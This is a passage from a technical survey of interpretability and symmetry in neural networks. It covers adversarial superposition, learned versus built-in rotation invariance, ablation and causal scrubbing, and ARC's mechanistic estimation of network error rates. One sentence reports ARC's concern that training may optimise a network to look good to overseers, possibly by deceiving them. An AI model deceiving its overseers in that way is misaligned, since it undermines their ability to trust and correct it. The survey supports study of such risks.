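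The same theory predicts when an attack on one network will fool another. Rotating all of a network's internal directions together leaves their overlaps unchanged, so the best attack stays the same. Networks trained from different random starting weights should therefore share attacks if the data lead them to similar overlaps. Attacks transferred 5 per cent of the time when features were uncorrelated, 33 per cent when classes were active in pairs, and 98 per cent when correlations arranged all the classes in a ring.

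Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers on CIFAR10 and narrowed the layer before classification. For each attack, they measured how well the overlaps between class directions predicted the attack's effect on classes other than the original and the target.

| Dimensions for ten classes | Correlation between predicted and actual effects | Accuracy on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|
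| 2 | 0.89 | 58.7% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 79.0% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.3% |

The prediction works best for the least accurate networks. Shi and colleagues also point out that robustness to attack stayed low and roughly flat across these widths. Giving every class its own dimension in the last layer didn't protect the networks, so their weakness must have come from earlier layers or from something other than superposition. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, but not that it is necessary.

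Evidence from ordinary image classifiers is less direct because nobody knows all their features. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activity as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. In the last stage of ResNet18, a standard image classifier, a strong attack raised the average number of active directions from 126 to 351. This fits the hypothesis, but attacked images differ from those the autoencoder learned from, so autoencoder error could account for part of the increase.

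Gorton and Lewis also found that autoencoders reconstructed adversarially trained classifiers more accurately, and took this as a sign of less superposition. Shi and colleagues contrasted this finding with a 2025 study by Bereska and colleagues, whose measure of the effective number of features sometimes rose as networks became more robust.

Several rival explanations do not require superposition. One is the nearly linear behaviour of networks, which lets small changes with matching signs add up in any long weighted sum. Such changes can shift the output of a unit that correctly adds 100 relevant inputs, each with a weight of 0.05, as easily as that of a unit that suffers interference from 100 irrelevant features. Another explanation is the shape of the boundaries between classes in high-dimensional space.

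A third explanation for adversarial examples, proposed by Ilyas and colleagues in 2019, is that networks rely on patterns that genuinely predict the label but are easy to disturb. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, connects this idea with superposition. In a toy network with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity tested. Ordinary training dropped none at the two highest levels. After adversarial training, fewer features had to share the network's 20 dimensions, which reduced superposition.

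The design made this outcome likely. Strong features had 30 times the amplitude of weak ones, and the attack's length was again 10 per cent of the average input's. That is roughly five to seven times the largest value a weak feature could take, so an attack could overwhelm any weak feature directly, without using interference.

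## Invariance learned from data and invariance built into the network

Designers can use data augmentation to teach a network that rotation doesn't matter, by training it on rotated copies of every picture. The network then usually gives consistent answers when new pictures of the same kind are rotated. It is less clear whether it has learned to ignore rotation in general or only for pictures like those it saw in training.

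### Measuring invariance over an orbit

Write f̄(x) for the average of a network's output over all transformed versions of x. The *orbit variance*

V(x) = average over g of (f(g·x) − f̄(x))²

is zero for every x exactly when the network's function is invariant. If the correct answer y is the same across the orbit, the average squared error splits into two parts:

average over g of (f(g·x) − y)² = (f̄(x) − y)² + V(x).

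Training on rotated copies therefore penalises orbit variance directly, but only on the orbits of the training pictures.

Suppose each picture has four pixels a, b, c and d, listed clockwise, and the task is to count the lit ones. Every training picture has exactly one lit pixel, and all four orientations appear. The network

a + b + c + d + max(0, a + b − 1)

makes no errors on these pictures, because the last term is always zero. When two neighbouring pixels are lit, it outputs 3 in one orientation and 2 in the other three, which is an orbit variance of 0.19.

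Shen, Nowara and colleagues (*Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance*, 2025) extend the measure to equivariant tasks, such as predicting the forces on a molecule's atoms. They rotate the input, run the network, rotate the output back and compute the variance of the results across rotations. When the loss is squared error, this variance divided by the total loss is the share of the loss that comes from imperfect equivariance.

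To measure a classifier's invariance, researchers compare its class probabilities across an orbit, the set of transformed versions of one picture, or count how many versions get the same label. A network that gives every picture the same answer scores perfectly on these measures. Checking accuracy normally exposes such a network, but a network trained on digits has no correct answer for a picture of a shoe. On unfamiliar data, it is therefore hard to rule out that the network is simply insensitive to differences between pictures.

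### How shared weights guarantee invariance

*Weight sharing* applies the same weights to every transformed version of a pattern. In the four-pixel network, this means replacing the last term with

max(0, a + b − 1) + max(0, b + c − 1) + max(0, c + d − 1) + max(0, d + a − 1).

A quarter turn moves each pixel to the next position, which only reorders these four terms, so their sum stays the same. This holds for every picture and any weights that the four terms share. The output can still be wrong. With two neighbouring pixels lit, the new network outputs 3 in every orientation, but the right answer is 2.

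Convolutional networks use the same weights at every position. *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data* (Perin and Deny, 2024) shows that this makes the output invariant to shifts if images wrap around at the edges and the last layer averages over all positions. A fully connected last layer gives each position its own weights, so invariance is no longer guaranteed.

Averaging the outputs over the orbit, as Lawrence and colleagues' network does, gives the same guarantee but requires running the network once per transformation. In *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026), a two-layer network trained on rotated copies failed to reach the target accuracy for groups of more than three rotations, while a network with built-in invariance succeeded. Averaging the first network's outputs over the orbit at test time made its results identical to the second's. Lyle and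 colleagues also recommend averaging at test time. They found that networks trained with averaging over a random sample of rotations came to depend on it, and that the loss without averaging rose during training.

### Digits and clothes, 2020 to 2024

The early experiments used small networks and two collections of small grey pictures, the MNIST digits and FashionMNIST, which shows clothes.

Lyle and colleagues trained fully connected networks on pictures of either digits or clothes, including all quarter turns of each picture, and measured orbit variance on both collections. Orbit variance became low on new pictures from the collection used for training. But as the digit network's orbit variance fell on digits, it rose on clothes. Orbit variance also differed much more between training runs on pictures from the collection the network hadn't seen.

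*In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) reached a milder conclusion. The researchers trained convolutional networks on digits rotated by random angles. They measured the networks' invariance to rotations in 45-degree steps on noisy, blurred and inverted digits, characters from another dataset, and greyscale photographs. They compared these networks with untrained ones and with networks that had rotation invariance built in.

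On the unfamiliar pictures, the layer before classification was far more invariant in the trained networks than in the untrained ones, and only slightly less invariant than in the networks with built-in invariance. In the class probabilities, however, the untrained networks were the most invariant and the ordinary trained networks the least. Kvinge and colleagues suspect that untrained networks score well because they hardly respond to their input. They conclude that learned invariance carries over mildly to unfamiliar data, and that built-in invariance may be safer when such data are likely.

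Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2023), in *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying*, asked whether a network with learned invariance also uses the same evidence at every angle. They trained five-layer fully connected networks on digits rotated by quarter turns and computed saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect the answer. They rotated the maps back to a common orientation and measured their similarity. They also measured the *logit error*, half the squared distance between the network's raw class scores for a picture and for its rotated version.

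| Network | Accuracy | Logit error | Saliency similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared weights | 94.6% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Augmentation only | 94.0% | 98.6 | 0.17 |
| Augmentation and regulariser | 87.9% | 0.02 | 0.95 |

The network trained with augmentation alone classified almost as well as the one with shared weights, but it relied on different pixels at different angles. The saliency maps keep only pixels within 10 per cent of the maximum before smoothing, so modest changes in emphasis can greatly lower their similarity. The test on unfamiliar data is better evidence. When Moskalev and colleagues blended the digits with FashionMNIST in increasing proportions, the augmented network's class probabilities rapidly became less consistent, even with slight blending, while those of the other two networks stayed consistent.

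Moskalev and colleagues use a regulariser that adds the logit error to the training loss, which penalises inconsistent scores directly. It lowered accuracy by about six percentage points for rotations and three for shifts. They attribute this to a loss of sensitivity to all changes in the input, including useful ones. Their proof does not fully support this explanation, because in a linear network the penalty for a single picture removes the response to the difference between the picture and its rotated copy but leaves the response to perpendicular changes unchanged. Their measurements on the trained nonlinear networks do support it, since every version of the regulariser reduced the largest response to small input changes.

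Gerken and Kessel (2024), in *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles*, trained convolutional networks on rotated pictures of clothes, then counted how many orientations of a digit got the same label as the unrotated digit. With quarter turns, individual networks trained with augmentation alone averaged 3.41 out of 4. That count always includes the unrotated digit, so about 80 per cent of the other three orientations got the same label. Averaging the outputs of 100 networks raised the score to 3.85, and networks with built-in invariance scored 4. With 16 rotations, the averaged networks scored 15.24, slightly above the 15.08 of the built-in design, which is only approximately invariant when a rotation doesn't map pixels exactly onto pixels.

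Gerken and Kessel prove that the average over infinitely many, infinitely wide networks trained on all rotated copies is exactly invariant on every input, even random noise. Rotation changes neither the distribution of the Gaussian starting weights nor the augmented data, so a network is as likely to develop a preference for upright shoes as the same preference for shoes on their side. *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) extends the result to networks of finite width, provided their architecture meets a condition that many networks satisfy. A single network's inconsistencies on unfamiliar pictures therefore come largely from its random starting weights, which is consistent with the large differences that Lyle and colleagues saw between training runs.

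### Why the results differ

The two groups disagree partly because they used different comparisons. Kvinge and colleagues call the carry-over mild because their trained networks were more invariant than untrained ones in the layer before classification. Moskalev and colleagues compared their trained networks with exact invariance. Both studies agree that, for class probabilities, built-in invariance is more reliable than learned invariance on unfamiliar pictures.

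The studies also used different networks. A fully connected network has separate weights for an upright stroke at each position in the picture. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole picture, and the edges and corners they detect occur in clothes as well as digits. Perin and Deny found remarkably low errors on rotated digits for a convolutional network that averages over positions, although rotation invariance is not built into it. They suggest that the network picks up local structure shared by all orientations of a digit. No study varied the architecture, the measure and the unfamiliar data one at a time, so the size of each effect is unknown.

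Some networks learn invariance by encoding a picture's content separately from its angle. Gupta, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Generalization in Robust Invariant Representation*, trained such a network to redraw the picture from the two codes. The content code stayed nearly the same under rotation when they moved from digits to clothes, from clothes to digits, or to unseen faces. Their test was fairly easy, though, because a picture's code only had to be closer to that of its rotated copy than to that of a random picture from another class.

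Invariance learned on some classes sometimes carries over to others. *Learning Online Visual Invariances for Novel Objects via Supervised and Self-Supervised Training* (2021) reports that convolutional networks trained on transformed pictures of as few as 50 objects stayed invariant to rotation for new classes, with about 90 per cent accuracy in a five-way choice. But Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) found in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?* that networks were much less invariant on classes with few training examples.

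Perin and Deny trained three kinds of network on digits at eight angles but left out the upright pictures of one digit, such as the 5. Accuracy on those missing pictures was considerably lower than on ordinary test pictures, even after more than 1,000 passes through the data. It improved gradually as they added more angles. According to their theory, a missing pose is easy to classify when it is closer to its neighbours in the orbit than to other digits. The network is then interpolating between nearby angles, which requires no general rule about rotation. The training data also favoured wrong answers on the missing pictures, since no upright picture in it was a 5.

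### Larger models since 2025

Recent work on larger models mostly concerns molecules, and designers of those models have been moving away from built-in symmetry. AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other biological molecules, does not have the built-in equivariance of AlphaFold 2 and relies on data augmentation instead.

Shen and colleagues studied three kinds of molecular model with 1 million to 400 million weights. Within 1,000 to 10,000 training steps, imperfect equivariance accounted for at most about 2 per cent of the loss on held-out molecules. The share later rose to between 5 and 10 per cent in a model that removes noise from atomic densities, because its other errors kept falling. In a model that generates protein backbones, it reached about 6 per cent at the worst noise level. EScAIP, a force-prediction model, had the lowest share, at a few tenths of a per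 cent or less. That figure is weaker evidence of learned equivariance, because EScAIP's internal features are rotation-invariant by design and only its output layer can break the symmetry.

These averages come from molecules like those in training. In *How simple can you go?* (2025), another molecular model had almost the same equivariance error on held-out test structures (0.060 kcal/mol/Å) as on structures from its training distribution (0.058). Neither study tests a change in data as large as the one from digits to clothes.

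*Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2026) reports worse results for models that predict the energies and forces of atoms. Designs with built-in rotational symmetry scored above 0.98 on its equivariance measure, and mostly 1.000, while three families without it scored close to 0. Shen and colleagues' measure expresses the violation as a share of a model's total error, but this score cannot, because it is computed without reference answers. A model can measurably break the symmetry without losing much accuracy.

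The best evidence about how transformers learn these symmetries comes from small models. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers to classify objects given as sets of points in space. The training data included copies of the objects that were rotated, shifted or rescaled by only small amounts, but the networks remained largely invariant under larger changes of the same kind.

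For shifts, attention often concentrated on a single landmark point, and the layer's output opposed each point's own vector. This is consistent with the layer subtracting the landmark's position to get relative coordinates. Shifting any object leaves these coordinates unchanged, provided that attention stays on the same landmark.

For rotations, the attention score between points xᵢ and xⱼ is proportional to xᵢᵀBxⱼ, where B is a learned matrix. If B is a multiple of the identity, the score is a multiple of the ordinary dot product and no rotation can change it. But Santos-Escriche and colleagues prove that the attention weights stay the same under a rotation R whenever

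xᵢᵀ(RBRᵀ − B)(xⱼ − xₖ) = 0

for all points in the object. This condition involves the points as well as B, so a network could meet it approximately on familiar objects and fail it on others. The attention weights did stay stable on held-out objects from the same collection. In a related equivariant task, another learned matrix was not a multiple of the identity, although its outputs behaved almost equivariantly on test objects. Santos-Escriche and colleagues suggest that the symmetry may hold only near the training data. They did not test other collections or intervene on the mechanisms.

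### Choosing between the two

Built-in invariance helps most when data are scarce. *Rotational equivariance and locality in data-driven subgrid-scale closures* (2026), on simulating turbulent flow, reports the largest benefit for small networks and small data sets. But among its networks that received only one point of the flow at a time, the equivariant version did worse than the ordinary ones at every data size.

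*Does equivariance matter at scale?* (2024) found that augmentation made an ordinary transformer as data-efficient as an equivariant one if training ran for thousands of passes through the data. The equivariant transformer still had lower error for the same number of arithmetic operations. However, that comparison favours it by ignoring running time. Equivariant designs can run 10 to 100 times slower, according to Shen and colleagues, partly because their code is less optimised. Domina, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries*, recommend building in only the minimum structure a model needs and letting it learn the rest.

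Built-in invariance does the most harm when orientation carries information. Suppose 6s and 9s are equally common and each 9 is exactly an upside-down 6. A network invariant to half turns must give both the same answer, so it can be right about them only half the time. Kvinge and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving out the 9s, as did Moskalev and colleagues. In real handwriting, 6s and upside-down 9s usually differ enough to reduce the harm, and Lawrence and colleagues' averaged network lost only 0.8 percentage points of accuracy on upright digits.

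Augmentation with half turns also prevents a network from telling 6 from 9, because the same picture then appears in training with both labels. But designers can restrict augmentation to tilts of up to 30 degrees, which trains a network to recognize sloping handwriting without confusing 6 and 9. Exact invariance can't be restricted in this way. If a 30-degree turn never changes the output, six in a row don't change it either, and together they turn a 6 into a 9.

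## What an explanation of a network assumes about its inputs

The layer that Zhang and colleagues trained does regression by one step of gradient descent, but only on isotropic prompts of the right scale. A complete explanation of a network must therefore include which inputs it covers and whether it holds for all of them, nearly all of them, or only on average.

### All inputs, most inputs or the average

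Let e(x) be the size of the error on input x. It can be the network's own error or the error of an explanation that predicts the network's output. A claim that the error is small can take three forms:

- e(x) ≤ ε for every input x.
- e(X) > ε with probability at most δ, when X comes from a stated distribution.
- The average of e(X) is at most ε, when X comes from a stated distribution.

The 20-bit count, which estimates the share of ones in a list of 100 bits from the first 20, satisfies a claim of each kind. Its error never exceeds 0.8 on any list, and it reaches 0.8 when 20 ones are followed by 80 zeros or 20 zeros by 80 ones. On shuffled lists with 50 ones, it is off by 0.5 about once in 5.7 million lists. Its root-mean-square error over all the training lists is about 0.08. If someone sorts the lists, only the limit of 0.8 is guaranteed to hold, and it is too loose to be useful.

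The other two claims still hold, with weaker bounds, after a mild change of distribution. If no set of inputs becomes more than K times as likely, the probability of a large error and the average error each grow by at most a factor of K. But a source that always sends the sorted list with 50 ones makes that list at least 10²⁹ times as likely as a shuffle does, so K is too large for these bounds to be useful.

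Errors with opposite signs can also cancel, as the errors of the 20-bit count do over all orders of a list. We can therefore infer little about any single output from a correct figure for a network's average output.

A mathematical proof about a network's accuracy still depends on the distribution of inputs. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that develops ways to predict a network's behaviour from its weights, discusses an example in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*. Gross and colleagues proved lower bounds on the accuracy of a small transformer. A proof that checks every possible input gives the exact accuracy but is very long, and shorter proofs give looser bounds. Accuracy is an average over inputs, so the bounds would change if some inputs became more common.

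### Ablation and causal scrubbing

Researchers often use *ablation* to test whether a component matters. They overwrite the component's activity and measure how much performance falls. *Zero ablation* sets the activity to zero, *mean ablation* sets it to its average over a data set, and *resampling ablation* sets it to its value on another input chosen at random from the data set.

Mean, resampling and zero ablation can disagree about whether a component is necessary when the data have a symmetry. For example, suppose a network does full least squares, and one component computes the inverse of S, the matrix that records how widely a prompt's inputs spread in each direction. The rest of the network multiplies by this inverse. If every prompt in the data set has its four inputs at the corners of the square (±1, ±1), S is always the identity. Mean and resampling ablation then change nothing,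 so the component looks unnecessary, but zero ablation turns every prediction into 0, so it looks essential. The rest of the network needs a matrix to multiply by, but it doesn't need information about the prompt, because the matrix is the same for all of these prompts.

If half the prompts instead have their inputs at the corners of the rectangle (±2, ±0.5), the average inverse becomes diag(0.625, 2.5). With hidden weights (1, 1) and the query (1, 1), mean ablation then gives 3.125 instead of 2 on both kinds of prompt. The component appears to matter even for the square prompts because the ablated output has changed, although the network processes those prompts exactly as before.

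Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) argues for resampling a component's activity. The claim being tested is usually that the component carries no information relevant to the task. Resampling removes any such information while keeping activity that really occurs, whereas zero and mean ablation can push the network into states that no input produces.

*Causal scrubbing* extends resampling to a whole hypothesis about a network. The researcher draws a simplified diagram of the computation and matches its parts to parts of the network. An algorithm then works backwards from the output, replacing a component's activity on one input with its activity on another wherever the diagram implies that the two inputs are equivalent for that component. It makes as many of these replacements as the hypothesis allows and compares average performance before and after.

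Redwood Research tested explanations of a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. An explanation with three claims recovered 72 per cent of the network's performance, while two less specific versions recovered 84 and 88 per cent. For *induction heads*, attention components that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it, the standard simple explanation recovered only 35 per cent, and a more detailed one recovered 86 per cent. The researchers tested the induction heads on web text they had selected because induction was likely to help there, so the last two percentages describe the heads' behaviour on that text.

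The data set also determines which hypotheses the method can tell apart. Redwood Research notes that the method cannot distinguish features that are perfectly correlated on the data. For example, if every list has exactly 50 ones in 100 bits, the number of ones in the first half always equals the number of zeros in the second half, so the method cannot tell which of these numbers a component reads.

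Scrubbing can even make a network look better than it is. In the earlier example, the interference from 100 features typically has size 0.5 when their signs are random and size 5 when the signs all agree. If the signs always agree in the data, but a hypothesis allows the algorithm to resample each feature's contribution separately, the scrubbed contributions have random signs and mostly cancel. Redwood Research notes that, in general, resampling correlated terms independently reduces the variance of their sum. By default, the algorithm takes all the unimportant inputs to a given component from the same random example, which preserves their correlations, but the problem remains when a hypothesis separates those inputs.

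### Estimates deduced from the weights

ARC proposes that explaining why a network has a low loss means producing a *mechanistic estimate* of that loss, one deduced from the network's structure and the input distribution rather than extrapolated from sample runs. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a network that outputs 0 or 1 on strings of n bits. Suppose a crude analysis suggests an average output of 0, but the network then outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, while a mechanistic estimate would be only 100/2ⁿ, because nothing in the analysis connects those 100 inputs with the others. Raising the mechanistic estimate requires finding the reason for the 1s in the network's weights.

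Such deductions can take far less computation than direct sampling, but they depend on properties of the inputs. ARC gives the example of a detector that flags an output as catastrophic when three conditions all hold. If each holds with probability one in a million and the three are independent, the probability of a flag is 10⁻¹⁸. About three million samples are enough to estimate this using independence, while direct sampling would take about 10¹⁸. But whether the conditions are independent depends on the input distribution as well as the network. If the three conditions always occurred together on new inputs, each could still have a probability of one in a million, but the detector would flag outputs a trillion times as often.

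ARC judges an estimate either by its accuracy for a given amount of computation or by *surprise accounting*, which measures in bits how much coincidence remains:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that outputs TRUE for all 256 settings of its eight inputs. With no explanation, each output counts as a coin flip, so the 256 TRUEs amount to 256 bits of surprise. Noticing that the last gate is an OR takes 1 bit, but it raises the chance of TRUE to 3/4 and reduces the total, including that bit, to about 107. The two halves of the circuit are exact opposites, so one of them must be TRUE. Checking all the matching gates takes 23 bits and leaves no surprise.

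The OR-gate explanation assumes that the two signals entering the gate are independent and each TRUE half the time. The 23-bit explanation is a proof that holds however often each input occurs.

### The smaller of two numbers

ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, applies this standard to trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. The best-studied ones read a list of numbers one at a time and output the position of the second largest. The smallest of these has 10 parameters and reads two numbers, so it outputs the position of the smaller one. It is wrong on about one in 13,000 pairs when the numbers are independent standard Gaussians.

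Its memory is a vector h of two numbers, which starts at zero. After reading each number x, the network replaces h with ReLU(Wh + wx), where W and w are weights. It then computes a score for each position from the final h and picks the higher score. None of these steps adds a constant, so in the plane of possible pairs (x₀, x₁), the difference between the two scores is

a₀x₀ − a₁x₁,

with positive coefficients that change only at certain rays from the origin. The rays divide the plane into six regions. In four of them, checking which coefficient is larger is enough to prove that the network always answers correctly. The other two regions contain the two halves of the line x₁ = x₀, where the numbers tie. There the coefficients agree to about 1 part in 2¹¹, or 2,048, so the network changes its answer at a line with a slope of about 1 ± 1/2,048 when the slope should be 1.

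A line with slope 1 + δ makes an angle of about δ/2 with the line of ties when δ is small. Each half of the line therefore has a wedge of wrong answers beside it, about 1/4,096 of a radian wide. Together the two wedges take up 1/2,048 of a radian out of a full turn of 2π, which is a share of

1/(2π × 2,048) ≈ 1/12,900.

ARC rounds this to 1 in 13,000 and reports that it is very close to the measured error rate.

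The last step, which turns an angle into a probability, uses rotational invariance. A pair of independent standard Gaussians is equally likely to point in any direction, so the probability that it lands in a wedge is the wedge's angle divided by 360 degrees. The pair's length doesn't matter, because multiplying both numbers by the same positive constant multiplies both scores by that constant and leaves the correct answer unchanged. The probability is therefore the same for every rotationally invariant distribution with no probability at the origin.

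The same weights have different error rates on other input distributions. The figures below follow from the geometry, with the two coefficients differing by exactly 1 part in 2,048 in both regions.

| Distribution of the two numbers | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Any rotationally invariant distribution, none at the origin | 1 in 12,900 |
| Independent and uniform between −1 and 1 | 1 in 8,200 |
| Gaussian with correlation 0.99 | 1 in 900 |
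| Gaussian with correlation −0.99 | 1 in 182,000 |
| Only pairs inside the wedges | 100 per cent |

The uniform pair is isotropic, exchangeable and sign-invariant, but it points towards the corners of its square more often than towards the sides. The line of ties, where the two values are equal, passes through two of those corners. For Gaussians with correlation ρ, the rate changes by a factor of √((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)).

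The last row describes near-ties. Suppose that for positive numbers the network's line lies slightly above the line of ties. The network gives the wrong answer for 10,000 followed by 10,002, and for every other pair in which the second number is larger by less than about 0.05 per cent. If all its inputs are such pairs, it is always wrong. It gives the right answer for 10,002 followed by 10,000, so putting each pair in random order would reduce the error rate to 50 per cent.

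In its surprise accounting, ARC counts 14 bits for the signs and sizes of individual weights, 4 for the coefficients in the four safe regions and about 22 for the two close matches. The total of about 40 bits plausibly equals the amount of optimisation that went into the weights, so ARC considers the network fully understood. ARC counts coincidences in the weights but takes the Gaussian inputs as given. If the inputs were correlated, the 40 bits would stay the same, but ARC would need a different estimate of the error rate.

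ARC also used the analysis to write down weights that make the score difference exactly 2(x₀ − x₁) in every region. A network with these weights gets every untied pair right, so its accuracy requires only that the inputs are not tied.

### The second largest of ten

Even with three numbers, checking each region separately takes more steps than ARC considers acceptable. For a network with 32 parameters and 98.5 per cent accuracy, the researchers used approximate symmetries in the weights to treat several regions at once. They roughly matched the efficiency of sampling and believe they more or less understand the network. A symmetry of the weights shows that the network treats two regions alike, but the regions count equally in an average only if inputs fall in both equally often.

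The next network ARC studied closely reads ten numbers, has 16 neurons and 432 parameters, and is right 95.3 per cent of the time on Gaussian inputs. ARC has not fully explained it, but its weights show approximately what five of the neurons compute. After the network has read t numbers, x₀ to xₜ₋₁, these neurons hold the following values.

| Neuron | Approximate value |
|---|---|
| 2 | max(0, x₀, …, xₜ₋₂) |
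| 4 | max(0, x₀, …, xₜ₋₁) − max(0, x₀, …, xₜ₋₂) |
| 7 | max(0, x₀, …, xₜ₋₁) − xₜ₋₁ |
| 6 | the same as neuron 7, but leaving xₜ₋₂ out of the maximum |
| 1 | the same as neuron 7, but leaving xₜ₋₃ out of the maximum |

Maxima that leave out one number are useful because leaving out the largest number gives the second largest. But every maximum in the table also counts zero as one of the numbers, because the memory starts at zero and a ReLU neuron can't go below zero.

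With the published weights, if all the numbers are negative, every maximum in the table is zero. Neurons 2 and 4 then hold 0, and neurons 1, 6 and 7 all hold −xₜ₋₁, the latest number with its sign reversed, so none of the five holds a running maximum. ARC does not report an experiment showing this. The probability that ten independent Gaussian numbers are all negative is 2⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, and it is the same for any sign-invariant distribution without zeros. Even if the network got all these lists wrong, they would account for only about 2 per cent of its errors.

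If exactly one number is positive, the five neurons can hold that number and the latest one, but none of the maxima they hold equals the second largest. This happens on 10 lists in 1,024. ARC built a 22-neuron network by hand that uses all ten leave-one-out maxima, and it is 99 per cent accurate. We would expect an error rate of about 1 per cent if this network failed on most lists with fewer than two positive numbers, though other errors could add up to the same figure.

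Some data consists of lists with no positive numbers, such as lists of log probabilities. Subtracting a large enough constant from any ten numbers also produces such a list, without changing which number is second largest. The task is therefore symmetric under adding a constant to every number, but the computation in these five neurons is not. Whether the network fails on such lists depends on the other eleven neurons, which could store the earlier numbers in some other way.

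In *Okay, you successfully nerd-sniped me into interpreting the model*, a commenter on the online post fitted the activity of neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 with a formula based on the largest number so far and on max(S, 0), where S is the second largest so far. Here too, a negative second-largest number counts as zero. The fit was close (R² = 0.992, but about 0.95 on some subsets). Another reader in the same discussion set all the inputs except the two largest to zero, which raised accuracy to 100 per cent and made the mechanism easier to see. But this changes the input distribution and removes the cases in which the network errs. None of this work has yet produced a mechanistic estimate of the 95.3 per cent.

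### Wide random networks

ARC has had more success with untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, May 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons, or fully connected networks, with independent Gaussian weights and standard Gaussian input vectors. It aims to estimate the average output of one particular network without running it.

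*Cumulant propagation* summarises the distribution of activity in each layer by its means, its covariances and, if there is enough compute, some higher-order *cumulants*, which are zero for a Gaussian and measure departures from one. It starts from the inputs, whose covariance matrix is the identity and whose other cumulants are all zero. Multiplying by a weight matrix changes the cumulants in a simple way, and the method approximates the activation function by polynomials. The mean it computes after the last layer is its estimate of the network's average output.

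Wu, Lecomte and colleagues prove that, for networks of width n and fixed depth with polynomial activation functions, the method reaches a mean squared error of order ε² in time proportional to n/ε², provided that ε² is at most of order 1/n². Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach the same error. In experiments with ReLU networks of width 256, the best versions of the method needed about 1,000 times less computation than sampling with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times less with four. With eight hidden layers, the versions that tracked fourth-order cumulants did worse than sampling. These savings are in arithmetic operations, and the unoptimised code often takes longer to run than sampling, according to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*.

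The method's advantage over sampling is largest for rare events. With about as much computation as 5,695 samples require, it estimated probabilities of about 1 in 570,000 with a relative error below 30 per cent. That many samples would usually include no such event.

The results assume Gaussian inputs, but this assumption can easily be relaxed in part. Multiplying the input of a ReLU network without biases by a positive c multiplies its output by c. The network's average output over a rotationally invariant distribution is therefore the average input length times the average output over unit vectors in all directions. The average length is about 16 for a standard Gaussian vector in 256 dimensions, and only this number changes for other rotationally invariant distributions.

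Contestants used the same fact in a public competition that ARC organised to improve on its method. Phase 1 used networks 256 units wide and 32 layers deep. In *predicting a network without running*, the participant jamesrahenry reports that formulas alone did worse there than the best sampling methods. Several teams replaced random inputs with 66,048 directions spread very evenly over the sphere. Such a set represents the average well only if all directions are equally likely. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* announced networks 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep, which should suit the formulas better.

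Cumulant propagation can start from any covariance matrix, but stretched Gaussian inputs are harder to handle because stretching the inputs is equivalent to stretching the first layer's weights, which then no longer satisfy the proof's assumptions. ARC had the same difficulty with a simpler problem, estimating the probability that a random direction lies on the positive side of all of several random planes. In 2025 it had a solution for planes whose orientations are all equally likely, but not for a general covariance matrix.

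Training the weights causes a more serious problem. Cumulant propagation drops higher-order departures from a Gaussian, which are small in a wide random network. ARC explains that particular higher-order departures can matter a great deal in a trained network, so the method would need advice about which ones to track. When Wu, Lecomte and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, the training worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suggest that the estimates may have become less reliable as the weights moved away from their random initial values.

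The distribution of real inputs also has no formula. In its June 2026 overview, ARC proposes learning this distribution from samples, then deducing the network's behaviour on it from the weights. ARC reasons that training has optimised the weights to look good to us, possibly by deceiving us, whereas nobody has optimised features of the inputs, such as the frequency of homework questions, for that purpose. ARC says it has spent very little time on this problem. A distribution learned from training data would inherit any symmetry of those data, so the estimate would describe the network's average behaviour on the training data even if users send different inputs.

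### Whether a symmetry makes an explanation weaker

An explanation that uses a symmetry covers fewer cases than one that works for every input, but it can explain the network's training performance just as well. If an explanation of the network that doubles the ink in the left half of a picture left out the symmetry, it would either be incomplete or falsely imply that the method also works on upright 3s.

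Naming the symmetry can also extend an explanation to more distributions. Running the 10-parameter network on a million Gaussian pairs would measure its error rate only for Gaussian pairs. The geometric argument gives the same rate for every rotationally invariant distribution, and it identifies near-ties as the inputs to worry about. Leaving the data set out of an ablation result doesn't make the result more general, as the example with square and rectangular prompts shows. Experiments are needed to find out whether such results hold on other data.

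What remains true without the symmetry depends on whether the network relies on it or only our calculation does. Zhang and colleagues' layer stores a constant that is wrong for stretched inputs, so its mechanism fails without the symmetry. The 10-parameter network compares two numbers correctly almost everywhere, and we assume rotational invariance only to convert the width of the wedges where it can err into an error rate. Without that assumption, it is still true for every input that the network can err only when the two numbers tie or differ by less than about 1 part in 2,048. This limit holds even if someone deliberately chooses difficult pairs, whereas the average error rate of 1 in 13,000 no longer applies.

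## Whether explanations carry over to new data, and how to state their limits

An explanation can fail on new data even when the network still performs well. If a language model uses different components for two kinds of question, a circuit that describes how it answers one kind leaves out what it does on the other. Conversely, Zhang and colleagues' regression layer gives wrong answers on stretched prompts, but the formula that explains the layer still predicts those answers exactly.

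### Circuits on new data

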